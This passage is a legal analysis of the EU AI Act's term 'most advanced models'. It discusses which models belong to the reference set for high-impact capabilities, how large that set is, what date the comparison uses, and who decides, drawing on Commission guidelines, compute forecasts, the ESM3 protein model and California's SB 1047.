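ENISA's access may have been enough to place Mythos 5 on the market, because ENISA is an outside organisation that uses the model in the EU. It doesn't matter whether ENISA pays. Anthropic would do better to argue that helping a public agency assess a security threat isn't a commercial activity than to argue that ENISA was only testing the model. The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026) does describe the use as testing, but the Blue Guide's exception is for products that are still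 in production, and Mythos 5 already had other approved users.

The export order is a problem for the Union-market reading. If a model must reach the EU to join the reference set, the US government can keep it out by banning its export. An American security decision could then change which European models have high-impact capabilities. The order makes no difference on the worldwide reading, because Mythos still had customers elsewhere.

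### Llama 4 and DeepSeek V4

Meta released two Llama 4 models as free downloads on 5 April 2025. Both are multimodal, meaning they handle images as well as text. Meta's acceptable use policy gives no rights to the multimodal Llama 4 models to people domiciled in the EU or companies with their principal place of business there. Meta presented the larger model, Maverick, as better than GPT-4o on many benchmarks, so Maverick was at least a plausible candidate for the reference set at the time.

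Meta refuses to supply Llama 4 to anyone in the EU, but its policy makes an exception for end users of products that contain the models. An American company could therefore build an assistant on Llama 4 and sell it in Europe. The model would then be on the Union market under the European Commission's guidelines.

Meta would also have the duties of the provider unless it had excluded use in the EU "in a clear and unequivocal way". That exclusion has to cover products that other companies intend to sell in the EU, but Meta's policy seems to allow them. Even a complete ban wouldn't keep the model off the Union market, because the American company would then be the provider instead of Meta. So even on the Union-market reading, a developer can't be sure that turning away European customers will keep a model out of the reference set.

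Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are a simpler case. On 24 April 2026, Artificial Analysis described DeepSeek's V4 Pro and V4 Flash as among the leading open-weight models, four days after ranking Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 first. Under the guidelines, a developer places a model on the market by uploading it to a public repository for download in the EU. The developer's nationality doesn't matter, and Hobbhahn and colleagues also include Chinese models in their table. But a Chinese model available only to customers in China could join the set only under the worldwide reading.

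The main doubt about DeepSeek's models is whether they are capable enough to count. The programmer Willison reports that an updated V4 Flash scored 50 on Artificial Analysis's index, which Claude Opus 5 led in August 2026 with 63 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). But an overall score can hide a model's strengths on particular tasks. In October, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro beat Gemini 4 Carbon on a test of office work, by 1678 points to 1609.

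The table shows which models could belong to the reference set if they were capable enough:

| Model and date | Worldwide reading | Union-market reading | General-availability reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon, 28 October to 9 November 2026 | yes | only if one of the first users was in the EU | no |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, from 10 November 2026 | yes | yes | yes |
| Claude Mythos preview, June 2026 | yes | only if a customer used it in the EU | no |
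| Claude Mythos 5, from 10 September 2026 | yes | probably | no |
| Llama 4, from 5 April 2025 | yes | once somebody sells a product containing it in the EU | no |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, from April 2026 | yes | yes | yes |

On the Union-market reading, several answers depend on customer lists and contracts that outsiders can't see. This is a serious weakness because every provider has to apply the definition to its own model. The general-availability reading is the easiest to check, but it leaves out models like Mythos, which developers restrict because they are so capable. As with internal models, leaving Mythos out of the reference set wouldn't exempt Anthropic from the extra duties if the Act applies to the model.

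## How many models can be among the most advanced at once?

The plural "models" in Article 3(64) doesn't specify how many models count as the most advanced, and the superlative "most advanced" suggests only that most models don't.

The European Commission goes slightly further in its 2025 guidelines, treating high-impact capabilities as equivalent to being "amongst the 'most advanced models'". On this view, any model that meets the test is also one of the models against which others are compared. That fits the reading that a model only has to match the least capable of the most advanced models.

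But this doesn't determine the size of the group. If the top three models in the ranking by Hobbhahn and colleagues are the most advanced, only those three match or exceed the third. If the top nine are the most advanced, only those nine match or exceed the ninth. Every possible cut-off satisfies the definition, so the number has to come from something other than the definition.

### From two models to dozens

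In December 2023, just after the political deal on the Act, the Commission published a page of questions and answers in which it said that the threshold of 10^25 FLOP captured the most advanced models of the time, "namely OpenAI's GPT-4 and likely Google DeepMind's Gemini". EuPC's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) reproduces the page.

The Commission named two models, and it wasn't sure about the second. The data used in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) include four models that had crossed the threshold by the end of 2023. The two the Commission didn't name were probably Inflection-2, whose developer reported almost exactly 10^25 FLOP, and GPT-4 Turbo, a newer version of GPT-4. The Commission may have overlooked Inflection-2 and treated GPT-4 Turbo as the same model as GPT-4, or it may have been giving examples rather than a complete list.

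The two names suggest that the Commission was thinking of a very small group. They are weak evidence of what the law means, though, because the page was about the compute threshold, not Article 3(64).

The European Commission stopped naming models after that. In new answers in late 2024, it described the group as the "state-of-the-art" models "at any given point in time" and wrote that "a handful of companies" developed the models with systemic risk. By then, the compute threshold already covered about two dozen models. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier later spoke of "large numbers of models" that would be presumed to pose systemic risk. In July 2026, when enforcement was about to start, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) again referred to "the most advanced GPAI models" without a list or a number.

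The AI Office's first requests for information, sent in August 2026, don't reveal the number either. Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026) reports that more than 30 providers received them. Commissioner Henna Virkkunen did not name the companies, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The lawyer Mätzler explains in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the requests went to providers of general-purpose models, and only those with systemic-risk models got extra questions. The number of providers with systemic-risk models is therefore probably well below 30.

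### Counting models by training compute

The best public count of models above 10^25 FLOP comes from Epoch AI, which lists 33. It reviewed the leading developers' releases, the top models in the main benchmark rankings and the most downloaded large models on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. The newest models on the list date from mid-2025. Twelve developers made the 33 models, but OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made 19 of them.

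The count is rough. For eight of the models, Epoch AI gives no compute figure and infers from their performance and their developers' hardware that they are above the threshold. For several others, it estimated compute from benchmark results, a method that was off by a factor of 2.2 on average when Epoch AI tested it on models with known compute. It also counts a model and its fine-tuned variants as one, so a count of separate releases would be higher.

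For comparison, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) puts at least 324 models above 10^23 FLOP, the Commission's rough threshold for a general-purpose model. Some of these may be too specialised to count as general-purpose. So in mid-2025, the compute presumption applied to about one general-purpose model in ten.

That share won't stay the same if the threshold doesn't move. Kumar and Manning forecast how many models will exceed a fixed line and how many will be close to the largest training run so far. They first project the total computing power available for AI, which they expect to grow about fourfold each year. They then assume that 40% of it goes into training released models, falling to 30% from 2027, and divide that amount between large and small models in the same proportions as in 2017 to 2023. These are their median forecasts:

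| Year | Above 10^25 FLOP by the end of the year | Above 10^26 FLOP by the end of the year | New models that year within a factor of ten of the largest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 | 7 | 14 |
| 2026 | 77 | 24 | 15 |
| 2027 | 117 | 47 | 16 |
| 2028 | 165 | 81 | 15 |

The forecast for 2028 has a wide 90% range, from 103 to 306 models above 10^25 FLOP. Some of these models will never reach the EU market. The forecast also leaves out versions modified by other companies, some of which could count as separate models.

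The general pattern is more reliable than the numbers. A fixed threshold covers more models every year, while a threshold tied to the largest training run covers about the same number of new models each year. Raising the fixed threshold to 10^26 FLOP would only delay this growth by about two years, because a 10^26 threshold would cover about as many models by the end of 2028 as 10^25 does at the end of 2026.

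The last column shows how many models were released in one year, but it can be used to estimate how many are near the frontier at a given moment. Training compute for leading models grows four- to fivefold a year, so a model that is the largest at release stays within a factor of ten of the frontier for about 18 months. Models released with less compute fall out of that range sooner. If new models are spread evenly over the range, roughly a dozen are within it at any time.

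Epoch AI expects fewer models than Kumar and Manning do. Since 2010, a median of 3 new models a year have used more than a tenth of the largest run's compute, and Epoch projects 11 in 2030, with a plausible range of 3 to 56. Both forecasts use the same database, but Kumar and Manning's figures for 2020 to 2023 range from 7 to 19 a year. Those recent years seem a better guide, because far more companies can afford large training runs now than in 2010.

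A relative threshold still needs a factor, and the Act does not specify ten. Kumar and Manning's median for 2026 is 15 models with a factor of ten, 7 with a factor of about three, and 22 with a factor of about thirty.

The cutoff for "frontier" models can easily change. In April 2025, Epoch AI defined them as models in the top five by training compute when they were released. By September, its *Data on AI Models* used the top ten. This is harmless in a database, but a similar change under the Act could decide which companies have legal duties.

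Compute is also a poor measure of which models are the most advanced. The largest training run on Epoch AI's list is xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP. Of the 25 models with a compute figure, only six, counting Grok-3, used at least a tenth of that. The six include Gemini 1.0 Ultra, from 2023, but not Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out more than a year later.

### When the leaders are almost level

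Capability rankings avoid this problem, but the top scores are often very close. In late October 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra led Artificial Analysis's index with 59, 58 and 57 points. By 17 November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was first and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second (Artificial Analysis, November 2026, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...*). A day later, Google's Gemini 4 Neon took third place (Artificial Analysis, November 2026, *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*).

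If the reference set were the top three models, all three would have been replaced in three weeks, though by models from the same three companies. This turnover alone makes a very small set hard to use, because a provider could prepare a rebuttal against one set of models and find a different set in place when it files.

The scores are also estimates. For a model that gets 95% of the GPQA Diamond questions right, the standard error is about 1.5 percentage points, twice the gap between first and third place in Vals AI's ranking. Nobody can tell from these scores which of the top three is the best at graduate-level science.

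Treating models as equal when the difference between them could be due to chance doesn't produce a clear group. Suppose that two models count as tied if they are no more than one point apart on Artificial Analysis's index. On the October scores, Carbon tied with Opus 5.5 and Opus 5.5 tied with Astra, but Carbon and Astra were more than one point apart.

The regulator then has to choose between two rules. The first counts only the leader and the models tied with it. This group has two members and excludes Astra, even though Astra is tied with Opus 5.5. The second rule counts every model tied with *any* member of the group, which adds Astra, then any model with 56 points, then any with 55, and so on down the ranking until there is a gap of more than one point. The regulator can use statistics to judge how confident to be that one model is better than another, but not to decide how much worse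 a model can be and still count as one of the most advanced.

Better tests wouldn't solve this. Exact scores would eliminate accidental ties, but someone would still have to decide whether a one-point gap matters.

Another approach is to draw the line where the ranking drops sharply. In the top ten of Hobbhahn and colleagues' table, the largest gap is between Claude 3.5 Sonnet in sixth place and Gemini 1.5 Flash in seventh, at 0.442. That would make six models the most advanced. But the gap between o1-mini in third place and Gemini 1.5 Pro in fourth is almost as large, at 0.426. If o1-mini had answered two more of the 198 GPQA-diamond questions correctly, that gap would have been the largest, and the group would have shrunk from six to three.

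When there is a clear natural break, it is still better than an arbitrary number. There was probably one in early 2023, when GPT-4 was far ahead of most other models. A clear break is less likely when many developers release strong models every few weeks. If progress at the top stalls, more models will catch up and close the remaining gaps.

### Different leaders for different capabilities

So far, each model has had one overall score. If the regulator compares capabilities one by one, the group of most advanced models usually gets larger, because different models lead in different fields.

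Suppose there are three models with these results, in per cent:

| Model | Science | Programming | Office work | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95 | 70 | 80 | 81.7 |
| B | 80 | 90 | 78 | 82.7 |
| C | 75 | 72 | 92 | 79.7 |

B has the best average, so a regulator that wanted a single leader would choose it. But A is the best at science, B at programming and C at office work. If leading in one field is enough, all three are among the most advanced.

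If a specialised model, D, scores 91 in programming, 60 in science and 55 in office work, it replaces B as the leader in programming, although its average is only 68.7. The leaders are now A, C and D. B still has the highest average of the four but is no longer in the group, because it doesn't come first in anything. To include models like B, a regulator that compared capabilities one by one would have to add the best all-round models or allow near-leaders in each field. Either change would make the group larger again.

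Real models differ in this way, though less neatly. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, for example, is much stronger in science than in software engineering. But strong models tend to be strong in most things, which limits the growth in the number of leading models. In Hobbhahn and colleagues' table, four benchmarks have only two leaders in total, o1-preview and o3-mini.

The number also depends on how finely one divides the capabilities. Programming could count as one capability or as separate ones for fixing bugs, designing websites and finding security flaws. With enough categories, nearly every decent model would lead in something.

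Regulators could keep the list short by judging models by their ability to cause the harms the law is meant to prevent. The European Commission's July 2026 press release lists several, including cyberattacks, manipulation of people, AI that escapes human control, and chemical or nuclear incidents. A model that is unusually good at breaking into computers would then count even if its overall score was ordinary. This would suit the Act's purpose but require very different tests from the general ones that Hobbhahn and colleagues propose.

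The wording of Article 3(64) favours an overall comparison. "Most advanced" describes the models, not the capabilities, which suggests that one first finds the most advanced models and then looks at what they can do. A model that leads in one narrow field and is mediocre elsewhere isn't an advanced *general-purpose* model in any ordinary sense.

### A separate group for each modality?

The Act's wording better supports separate groups by modality, meaning the type of data a model takes in or produces, such as text, images or video. Annex XIII lists the criteria for designation, and its point (d) mentions a model's input and output modalities and "the state of the art thresholds for determining high-impact capabilities for each modality". The legislators apparently expected the threshold to differ between, say, language models and image models.

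Epoch AI's list of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP includes OpenAI's Sora and Google's Veo 2 and Veo 3, which turn text into video. Under the guidelines, such models can be general-purpose because video generation is flexible enough to serve many tasks. If these three are general-purpose and Epoch AI is right about their compute, they are presumed to have high-impact capabilities.

Google could try to rebut the presumption that Veo 3 has high-impact capabilities by arguing that it can't write a program or answer a physics question, so it doesn't match the most advanced models. That argument would be convincing if all models worldwide were ranked together, but it would fail if video models had a separate threshold, since Veo 3 was one of the best video models when it came out.

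Setting that threshold would be difficult. According to Epoch AI, the leading video models have no standard benchmarks, so it had to rely partly on tests of which videos people preferred. Point (d) is also only a criterion for designation and doesn't change the definition in Article 3(64). The Commission could reasonably use point (d) when designating a video model, but it is a weaker basis for dividing the reference set in ordinary cases.

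If the Commission did divide the set into groups, the total would include the leading models from each. For example, five each for text, images and video would make 15, or fewer if some models lead in more than one group.

### The case of ESM3

Point (d) also gives "biological sequences" as an example of a special type of input or output. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) cites this as part of its argument. The company EvolutionaryScale made ESM3, a model for designing proteins. A user enters part of a protein's sequence, structure or function, and the model fills in what is missing.

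Qureshi and colleagues want ESM3's provider to have the extra duties because they think the model could make biological weapons easier to develop. They judge that it could help with four of the seven steps in a biological attack. They call these ratings subjective and acknowledge that other researchers doubt that current biological tools add much to the real-world risk.

Legally, their argument has three main parts:

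- Recital 98 says that models with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data, should count as having significant generality. The smallest version of ESM3 has 1.4 billion.
- ESM3 can do several distinct things, such as predicting a protein's shape, describing its function and designing new sequences.
- It is at the state of the art in protein design, and the Act mentions both biological sequences and the risk that AI could lower barriers to weapons development.

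Despite this, they conclude that the Act doesn't meaningfully regulate ESM3 at present. Only general-purpose AI models can be classed as having systemic risk, and the Commission's rough test for those requires a model to generate language, or images or video from text. ESM3 handles only protein data. The Commission's guidelines also list models of weather or other physical systems as examples of models that are too narrow to be general-purpose.

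Under the Commission's guidelines, a model that fails the rough test is still general-purpose if it "exceptionally" displays significant generality and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The main question is whether tasks within a single field can be distinct enough. The guidelines suggest they can't, since they treat a model trained for chess or video games as out of scope if it can only do a narrow set of tasks. But protein design has many more uses than chess, and the Act doesn't define generality.

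There is also a problem with the compute figure. Qureshi and colleagues write that even the smallest version of ESM3 took 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP, ten times the Commission's threshold for general-purpose models. They also give it 1.4 billion parameters and 771 billion tokens of training data. With the usual six operations per parameter per token, that comes to:

6 × 1.4 billion × 771 billion ≈ 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP

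That is about 15 times below the threshold. The published figure would be right for the small model only if it had gone through its training data about 165 times. The figure fits the largest version much better, since a single pass with 98 billion parameters takes 4.5 × 10^23 FLOP and a little over two passes would be enough. If the figure belongs to the largest version, the small one, which anyone can download, fails both parts of the rough test.

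Even if a court held that ESM3 is a general-purpose model, it wouldn't match the most advanced ones in an overall ranking, because it can't answer questions or write code. It would qualify as one of the most advanced only if it were compared just with other protein models. Those models would then have to count as general-purpose too, and chemistry, materials science and weather forecasting could each have their own leading models. The most advanced models would then include the best one in every field of science, which is hard to reconcile with a law about general-purpose models.

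Qureshi and colleagues suggest several remedies. They prefer that the Commission designate ESM3 and revise its guidelines. Another remedy is to amend Article 51 so that the Commission could designate dangerous models whether or not they are general-purpose. An amendment would take longer, but it seems the better solution because it addresses the biological risk directly without stretching the meaning of "general-purpose" or "most advanced".

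### A handful of leaders, or every model near the frontier?

Two readings remain. On the *narrow reading*, the most advanced models are the few leaders, perhaps three to six. On the *broad reading*, they are all the models near the frontier, which could mean a dozen or several dozen.

The superlative "most advanced" supports the narrow reading, as do the Commission's two examples from 2023. The Commission also wrote in 2024 that the compute threshold should continue to "single out" the most advanced models, which fits a small group better than a group of fifty.

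The total number of general-purpose models also puts some limit on the broad reading. In *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), AI Accountability Lab found 39 of the public training summaries required by the Act and believed that another 20 models lacked one. That suggests about 60 models, not counting those whose providers have until 2027 to publish a summary. If 30 of the 60 were "the most advanced", the phrase would mean little more than "better than average".

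The number of models that count as the most advanced can decide whether a smaller provider's rebuttal has a chance. Epoch AI estimates that Mistral Large is above the compute threshold, so Mistral would need a rebuttal. If only the top six models in Hobbhahn and colleagues' table count, Mistral can show a wide gap between them and its model. If the top nine count, the gap is within the margin of error, and if the top ten count, Mistral's model is one of them.

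In late 2024, the Commission estimated that a training run of 10^25 FLOP cost tens of millions of euros, so the presumption affects few start-ups. The broad reading is a bigger concern for companies that get good results with little compute. They could meet the definition without reaching the threshold, and they may have only a few people to carry out risk assessments.

The narrow reading leaves more risk uncovered, because a model that is slightly worse than the leaders can usually cause nearly as much harm. If only the top three models in the table count, DeepSeek-V3, in fifth place, doesn't have high-impact capabilities. Epoch AI doesn't list it as above 10^25 FLOP either, so it would meet neither test, even though anyone can download it and remove its safeguards.

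Kumar and Manning ask whether risk depends on a model's absolute level of capability or on its distance from the frontier. A model that can help someone carry out a serious cyberattack can still do so after three better models have come out. On the other hand, the newest abilities appear first in the leading models, and these are the abilities that people understand least and have had no time to prepare for. The Act's relative definition gives weight to the second concern, but the first remains.

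Designation fills part of the gap, but the Commission has to decide on each model separately, and the duties start only when the provider learns of the decision. This process works for a few exceptional models but would be slow for twenty.

The broad reading also has a drawback for safety, since the AI Office would have to spread its staff over more models. Kumar and Manning suggest that governments could deal with growing numbers of models by excluding some, or by keeping them but lightening the duties for the less risky ones and hiring more supervisors. The second option would make the exact cutoff less important, because a provider whose model just qualified would have only slightly more to do than one whose model just missed.

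## At what date is the group fixed?

Article 3(64) gives no date for the comparison, whereas the similar British definition includes the word "today's". The top three models can all change within three weeks, so whether a model has high-impact capabilities can depend on the date of the comparison.

On the *enactment reading*, the most advanced models are those that led when the EU adopted the Act. On the *assessment reading*, they are those that lead when somebody assesses the model in question. On the *release reading*, they are those that led when that model's provider released it.

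OpenAI's GPT-5 shows how much the date matters. It led Epoch AI's ranking in August 2025 and has since fallen to 71st. On the enactment reading, it qualifies permanently because it was ahead of every ranked model from 2024. It also qualifies permanently on the release reading. On the assessment reading, it qualified in August 2025 but wouldn't today, unless the group includes about 70 models.

### The text and the Commission's position

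The enactment reading is predictable, since every provider would compare its model with the same few models. But it still needs an exact date. The Act is dated 13 June 2024 and entered into force on 1 August. Between those dates, Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scores well above GPT-4o in Hobbhahn and colleagues' table. A level fixed in 2024 would also cover more models every year, until almost any new general-purpose model matched "the most advanced" models of 2024. That is hard to reconcile with Article 51(3), which requires thresholds that reflect the state of the art.

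Fixing the group at the date of a model's release has a precedent in the 1985 product liability directive, which holds a producer to the scientific knowledge that existed when it put the product into circulation. Each model would be compared once, and later models couldn't change the result. But the providers of two equally capable models could have different duties just because one model came out a year earlier. And since a provider may have to notify the Commission long before release, it often couldn't know which models its own would be compared with.

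The European Commission favours the assessment reading. In paragraph 38 of its 2025 guidelines, it says it does not consider high-impact capabilities a fixed level and expects the level to change "as capabilities increase and risks evolve". Under paragraph 39, which covers rebuttals, the Commission will assess whether the model is among the most advanced "at the time of notification". Taken literally, that wording excludes rivals released between the notification and the Commission's decision, however long the decision takes.

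The European Commission had already taken this view in its questions and answers of late 2024, where a model has systemic risk if it is one of the most advanced "at that point in time" or has an equivalent impact. A version from about March 2025, *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, keeps this phrase but also mentions the most advanced models "so far". The two phrases usually cover the same models, because the current leaders normally have the best results so far. They differ if a developer withdraws a leading model, because its results are still among the best "so far" but it is no longer one of the most advanced "at that point in time".

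Lawyers and other experts have also mostly read the Act as describing a group that changes over time. Technology's Legal Edge, a law-firm blog, describes "the most advanced models" as a deliberately broad standard that should evolve. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, people who drafted the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice wrote that 10^25 FLOP may have been the right threshold when the Act passed but could soon stop tracking the most advanced models. That concern assumes the group changes.

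The notification date doesn't work for every model. A model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP normally triggers no notification, so the natural date for the comparison is the day it first has high-impact capabilities, probably near the end of training. If the Commission designates a model, the date of its decision makes more sense, because the duties start when the provider learns of the decision.

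### Comparing a model that doesn't exist yet

A provider may have to notify the Commission, and submit any rebuttal, before the large pre-training run starts. At that point it has no model to test, but it can use forecasts, for example from scaling analyses, in which developers measure how results improve across smaller training runs and extrapolate to the planned one.

The provider compares the results it expects from its future model with the actual results of today's most advanced models. By the time it releases its model, new rival models may have surpassed those.

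Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is a good test case, although Meta released it before the notification duty applied. Suppose the duty had already existed and Meta had notified the Commission in mid-March 2024 with a perfect forecast. The scores are from Hobbhahn and colleagues' table, where Llama gets 0.523:

| Date of comparison | Leading models | Does Llama match them? |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-March 2024, assumed notification | Claude 3 Opus (0.493) | yes, narrowly |
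| 13 June 2024, date of the Act | GPT-4o (0.993) | no |
| 23 July 2024, Llama's release | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (1.779) and GPT-4o (0.993) | no |

At the notification date, Meta's rebuttal would probably have failed. Four months later, with the same model, it would have had a decent argument.

The example is rough. Developers updated several of these models after release, so the scores may belong to later versions. Gemini 1.5 Pro isn't in the table for the same reason, although Google was already testing it with selected users in March. The gap between Llama and Claude 3 Opus is too small to mean much. If the group had been large enough in July to still include Claude 3 Opus, Llama would have matched the group's weakest member on all three dates.

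Because the most advanced models keep improving, an earlier comparison date nearly always lowers the capability a model needs to count as high-impact. The Commission's choice of an early date is therefore the stricter option for providers. Its practical advantage is that a provider has to forecast only its own model's capabilities, not what its competitors will release next year.

The date also depends on how accurately a provider estimates its training compute. A provider that expects to use 9 × 10^24 FLOP doesn't have to notify at first, but it has to monitor its compute and notify once it knows that it will cross the threshold, which could be months into training. Its model would then be compared with stronger models than an identical model would be if its provider had estimated correctly from the start.

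If the Commission accepts a rebuttal and the finished model turns out much better than forecast, the provider has to notify again and may lose its exemption. But if the Commission rejects a rebuttal and the model turns out worse than forecast, the guidelines give the provider no way to have the decision reconsidered. Article 52(5) allows requests for reassessment, but only for models that the Commission has designated. A second comparison shortly before release would solve this problem and also take account of rivals released during training.

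Under paragraph 39, the Commission will also consider how far the model's compute exceeds a fixed threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Llama's training run, at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, was among the largest of mid-2024, but it used less than a tenth of the compute that xAI used for Grok-3, which came out in early 2025. A model with Llama's compute still exceeds the threshold by the same amount, but this is now much weaker evidence that the model is among the most advanced.

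### Old models with the same risks

*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* criticises the moving standard because, when new models come out, older ones can lose their systemic-risk status even though their risks and uses haven't changed. The article calls this a "moving target problem".

One reply is that the compute presumption doesn't depend on how a model compares with others. OpenAI very likely used more than 10^25 FLOP to train GPT-5. If so, the Act presumes that GPT-5 has high-impact capabilities no matter how many models overtake it. A provider presents its rebuttal with its notification, so OpenAI also has no obvious way to argue later that GPT-5 is no longer among the most advanced models. In practice, then, few large models should lose their status just because they get old.

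This protection lasts only as long as the threshold stays at 10^25 FLOP. If the Commission raised it to 10^26, every model trained with between those amounts of compute, including Llama 3.1 405B, would immediately lose the presumption. The Commission could avoid this by applying the new threshold only to models released after the change. The presumption also doesn't cover efficient models whose training compute never reached 10^25 FLOP.

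The Commission can designate those models under Annex XIII. An overtaken model may no longer match the leaders' capabilities, but it can still have an equivalent impact, for example because millions of people use it. The Commission acknowledges in its questions and answers that models behind the state of the art can pose systemic risks through their reach, their scalability or the software around them. A designated provider can ask for a reassessment after six months at the earliest, and must give "objective, detailed and new reasons". The arrival of stronger rivals is objective and new, but it isn't evidence that the model's own risks have gone away.

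Designation is open to challenge because Article 3(65) ties systemic risk to high-impact capabilities. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* interprets this to mean that the risk has to be significantly higher in the most advanced models than in others. On that interpretation, even a very serious risk isn't systemic if it is about equally high in both, so a risk could stop being systemic because it had become common among models. The provider of a designated older model could use this argument against the Commission.

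The Commission also defends the moving standard in its questions and answers, on the ground that society may adapt to more advanced models. This is plausible for some risks, because software companies with better models can find and fix many of the flaws that people could have exploited with an older one. It is less convincing for other harms, such as the article's example of fake nude images, which people make with image models well behind the frontier.

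The article's second objection is that the definition becomes "entirely fuzzy" when progress stalls. It does become harder to say which models lead when twenty of them perform about equally well. But if a model only has to match the weakest member of the group, the bar is in nearly the same place whichever of the twenty the Commission picks. The difficult cases are models just below the twenty. A long plateau would also bring the extra duties to many more companies, as slower developers caught up with a bar that had stopped rising.

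The EU's Digital Services Act largely avoids the problem. It gives extra duties to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union, so a platform doesn't lose its status because a rival grows faster. The article recommends that the AI Act also separate the definition of systemic risk from the criteria for which providers have extra duties. Legislators could base those criteria on compute, benchmark results, company size or release after a chosen date. A cutoff date would be simple to apply, and no model would lose its status by ageing, but older models would stay outside the rules even if they were dangerous.

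### California's comparison with 2024

In 2024, California considered a test with a fixed date. Senate Bill 1047, which Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February, applied its safety duties to "covered models". The first version of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) defined these as models trained with more than 10^26 operations "in 2024", or models with similar performance on common benchmarks.

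Taken literally, a model trained with the same compute in 2025 would not have met the first condition. The date was left over from earlier drafting, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), and Wiener agreed to remove it there. The version of 16 April, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), covered two kinds of models:

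- models trained with more than 10^26 operations in any year;
- models trained with enough compute that one could reasonably expect them to perform at least as well as a model trained with more than 10^26 operations in 2024.

The second condition works like the enactment reading of Article 3(64). Suppose a model trained with 10^26 operations scored 70% on some benchmark in 2024, and better methods allow a model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations to match that score in 2026, when the leading models score 95%. California's bill would have covered the 2026 model. On the Commission's reading of the EU definition, that model would fall well short of the most advanced ones, although the compute presumption would still apply to it.

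California's test would also have been hard to apply because, as far as is publicly known, no model released in 2024 was trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers would have had to compare their models with an estimate of how such a model would have performed.

The bill would also have let developers claim an exemption from most of its duties for harmless models. A model had to do worse on all the relevant benchmarks, and have no greater general capability, than a model that clearly lacked hazardous capabilities or already had an exemption. A model that others had overtaken would therefore have kept its duties unless it was also weaker than a model that people already had good reason to consider safe. Being weaker than such a model seems a better reason for lighter duties than a low rank.

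The California Legislature deleted the comparison with 2024 in the 5 June version of the bill. That version covered a model only if it both used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in computing power. MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal* explains that critics had feared the old wording would cover smaller models over time.

Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out in *SB 1047 Is Weakened* that the change reversed how the law's coverage would shift over time. The old test would have covered more models as training methods improved, while the new one let developers use more compute each year before the duties applied, because compute keeps getting cheaper. He cited a rough estimate that 10^26 operations already cost about $70 million. At that price, a model would have needed about 1.4 × 10^26 operations to reach $100 million.

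Under the final bill, a state agency could adjust the compute threshold from 2027 but not the cost threshold, according to Inside Global Tech. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected in his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024) that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, while smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. The comparison that the legislature had deleted in June would have partly met this objection, because it could cover smaller models with strong general performance, but it would have done little to cover specialised ones.

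## Who decides which models are in the group?

The provider makes the first assessment, the Commission can overrule it, and the EU courts make the final decision. As of early December 2026, neither the Commission nor a court was publicly known to have named the models in the group in a binding act.

### The provider's own assessment

A provider's assessment of its own model does not bind anyone else, but it is often the only assessment made. The European Commission expects a provider's notification to state the training compute to two significant figures and explain how the provider estimated it. Providers normally do not notify the Commission about models trained with less than 10^25 FLOP, so the Commission has to find out about those models some other way.

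Three organisations told EU leaders in an open letter that the most demanding duties depend on providers' self-declarations, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The organisations want the EU to build the capacity to check claims about compute and test results itself.

The Commission already has the legal powers to do this. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), it can demand as much access to a model as the provider's own employees have, including access to the weights. It can also appoint outside experts to run the tests, and it can make the provider switch off logging that would record them.

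Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that the meaning of "frontier" still depends partly on providers' own criteria. This is less of a problem for the compute presumption, because the Act sets the threshold and the provider only supplies an estimate. But when a provider compares capabilities, it chooses the rival models, the benchmarks and the test conditions. Martino Lena proposes a public taxonomy that would make providers' safety choices visible without telling them what to choose. Something similar would help with rebuttals. The Commission could ask every provider to name the models it used for comparison and explain why it chose them.

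If a provider fails to notify the Commission of a model that meets the condition in Article 51(1)(a), the Commission can designate the model and fine the provider. Under the guidelines, the extra duties then date back to the day the model met that condition. If the Commission instead designates a model under the criteria in Annex XIII, the duties start only when it informs the provider.

### Guidelines, decisions and delegated acts

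The 2025 guidelines don't bind providers or courts, but the European Commission will base its enforcement on them. A provider that doesn't follow them should expect a dispute.

The guidelines do restrict the Commission itself. In *Dansk Rørindustri* (2005), a case about a cartel of heating-pipe makers, the Court of Justice held that an authority can't depart from its own published rules of practice in an individual case unless its reasons are compatible with equal treatment. So if the Commission compares one model with the leaders at the notification date, as the guidelines provide, it would need a good reason to use another date for the next model. This does little to limit its choice of reference set, because the guidelines don't specify the set's members or size. The method that Hobbhahn and colleagues propose has no legal force.

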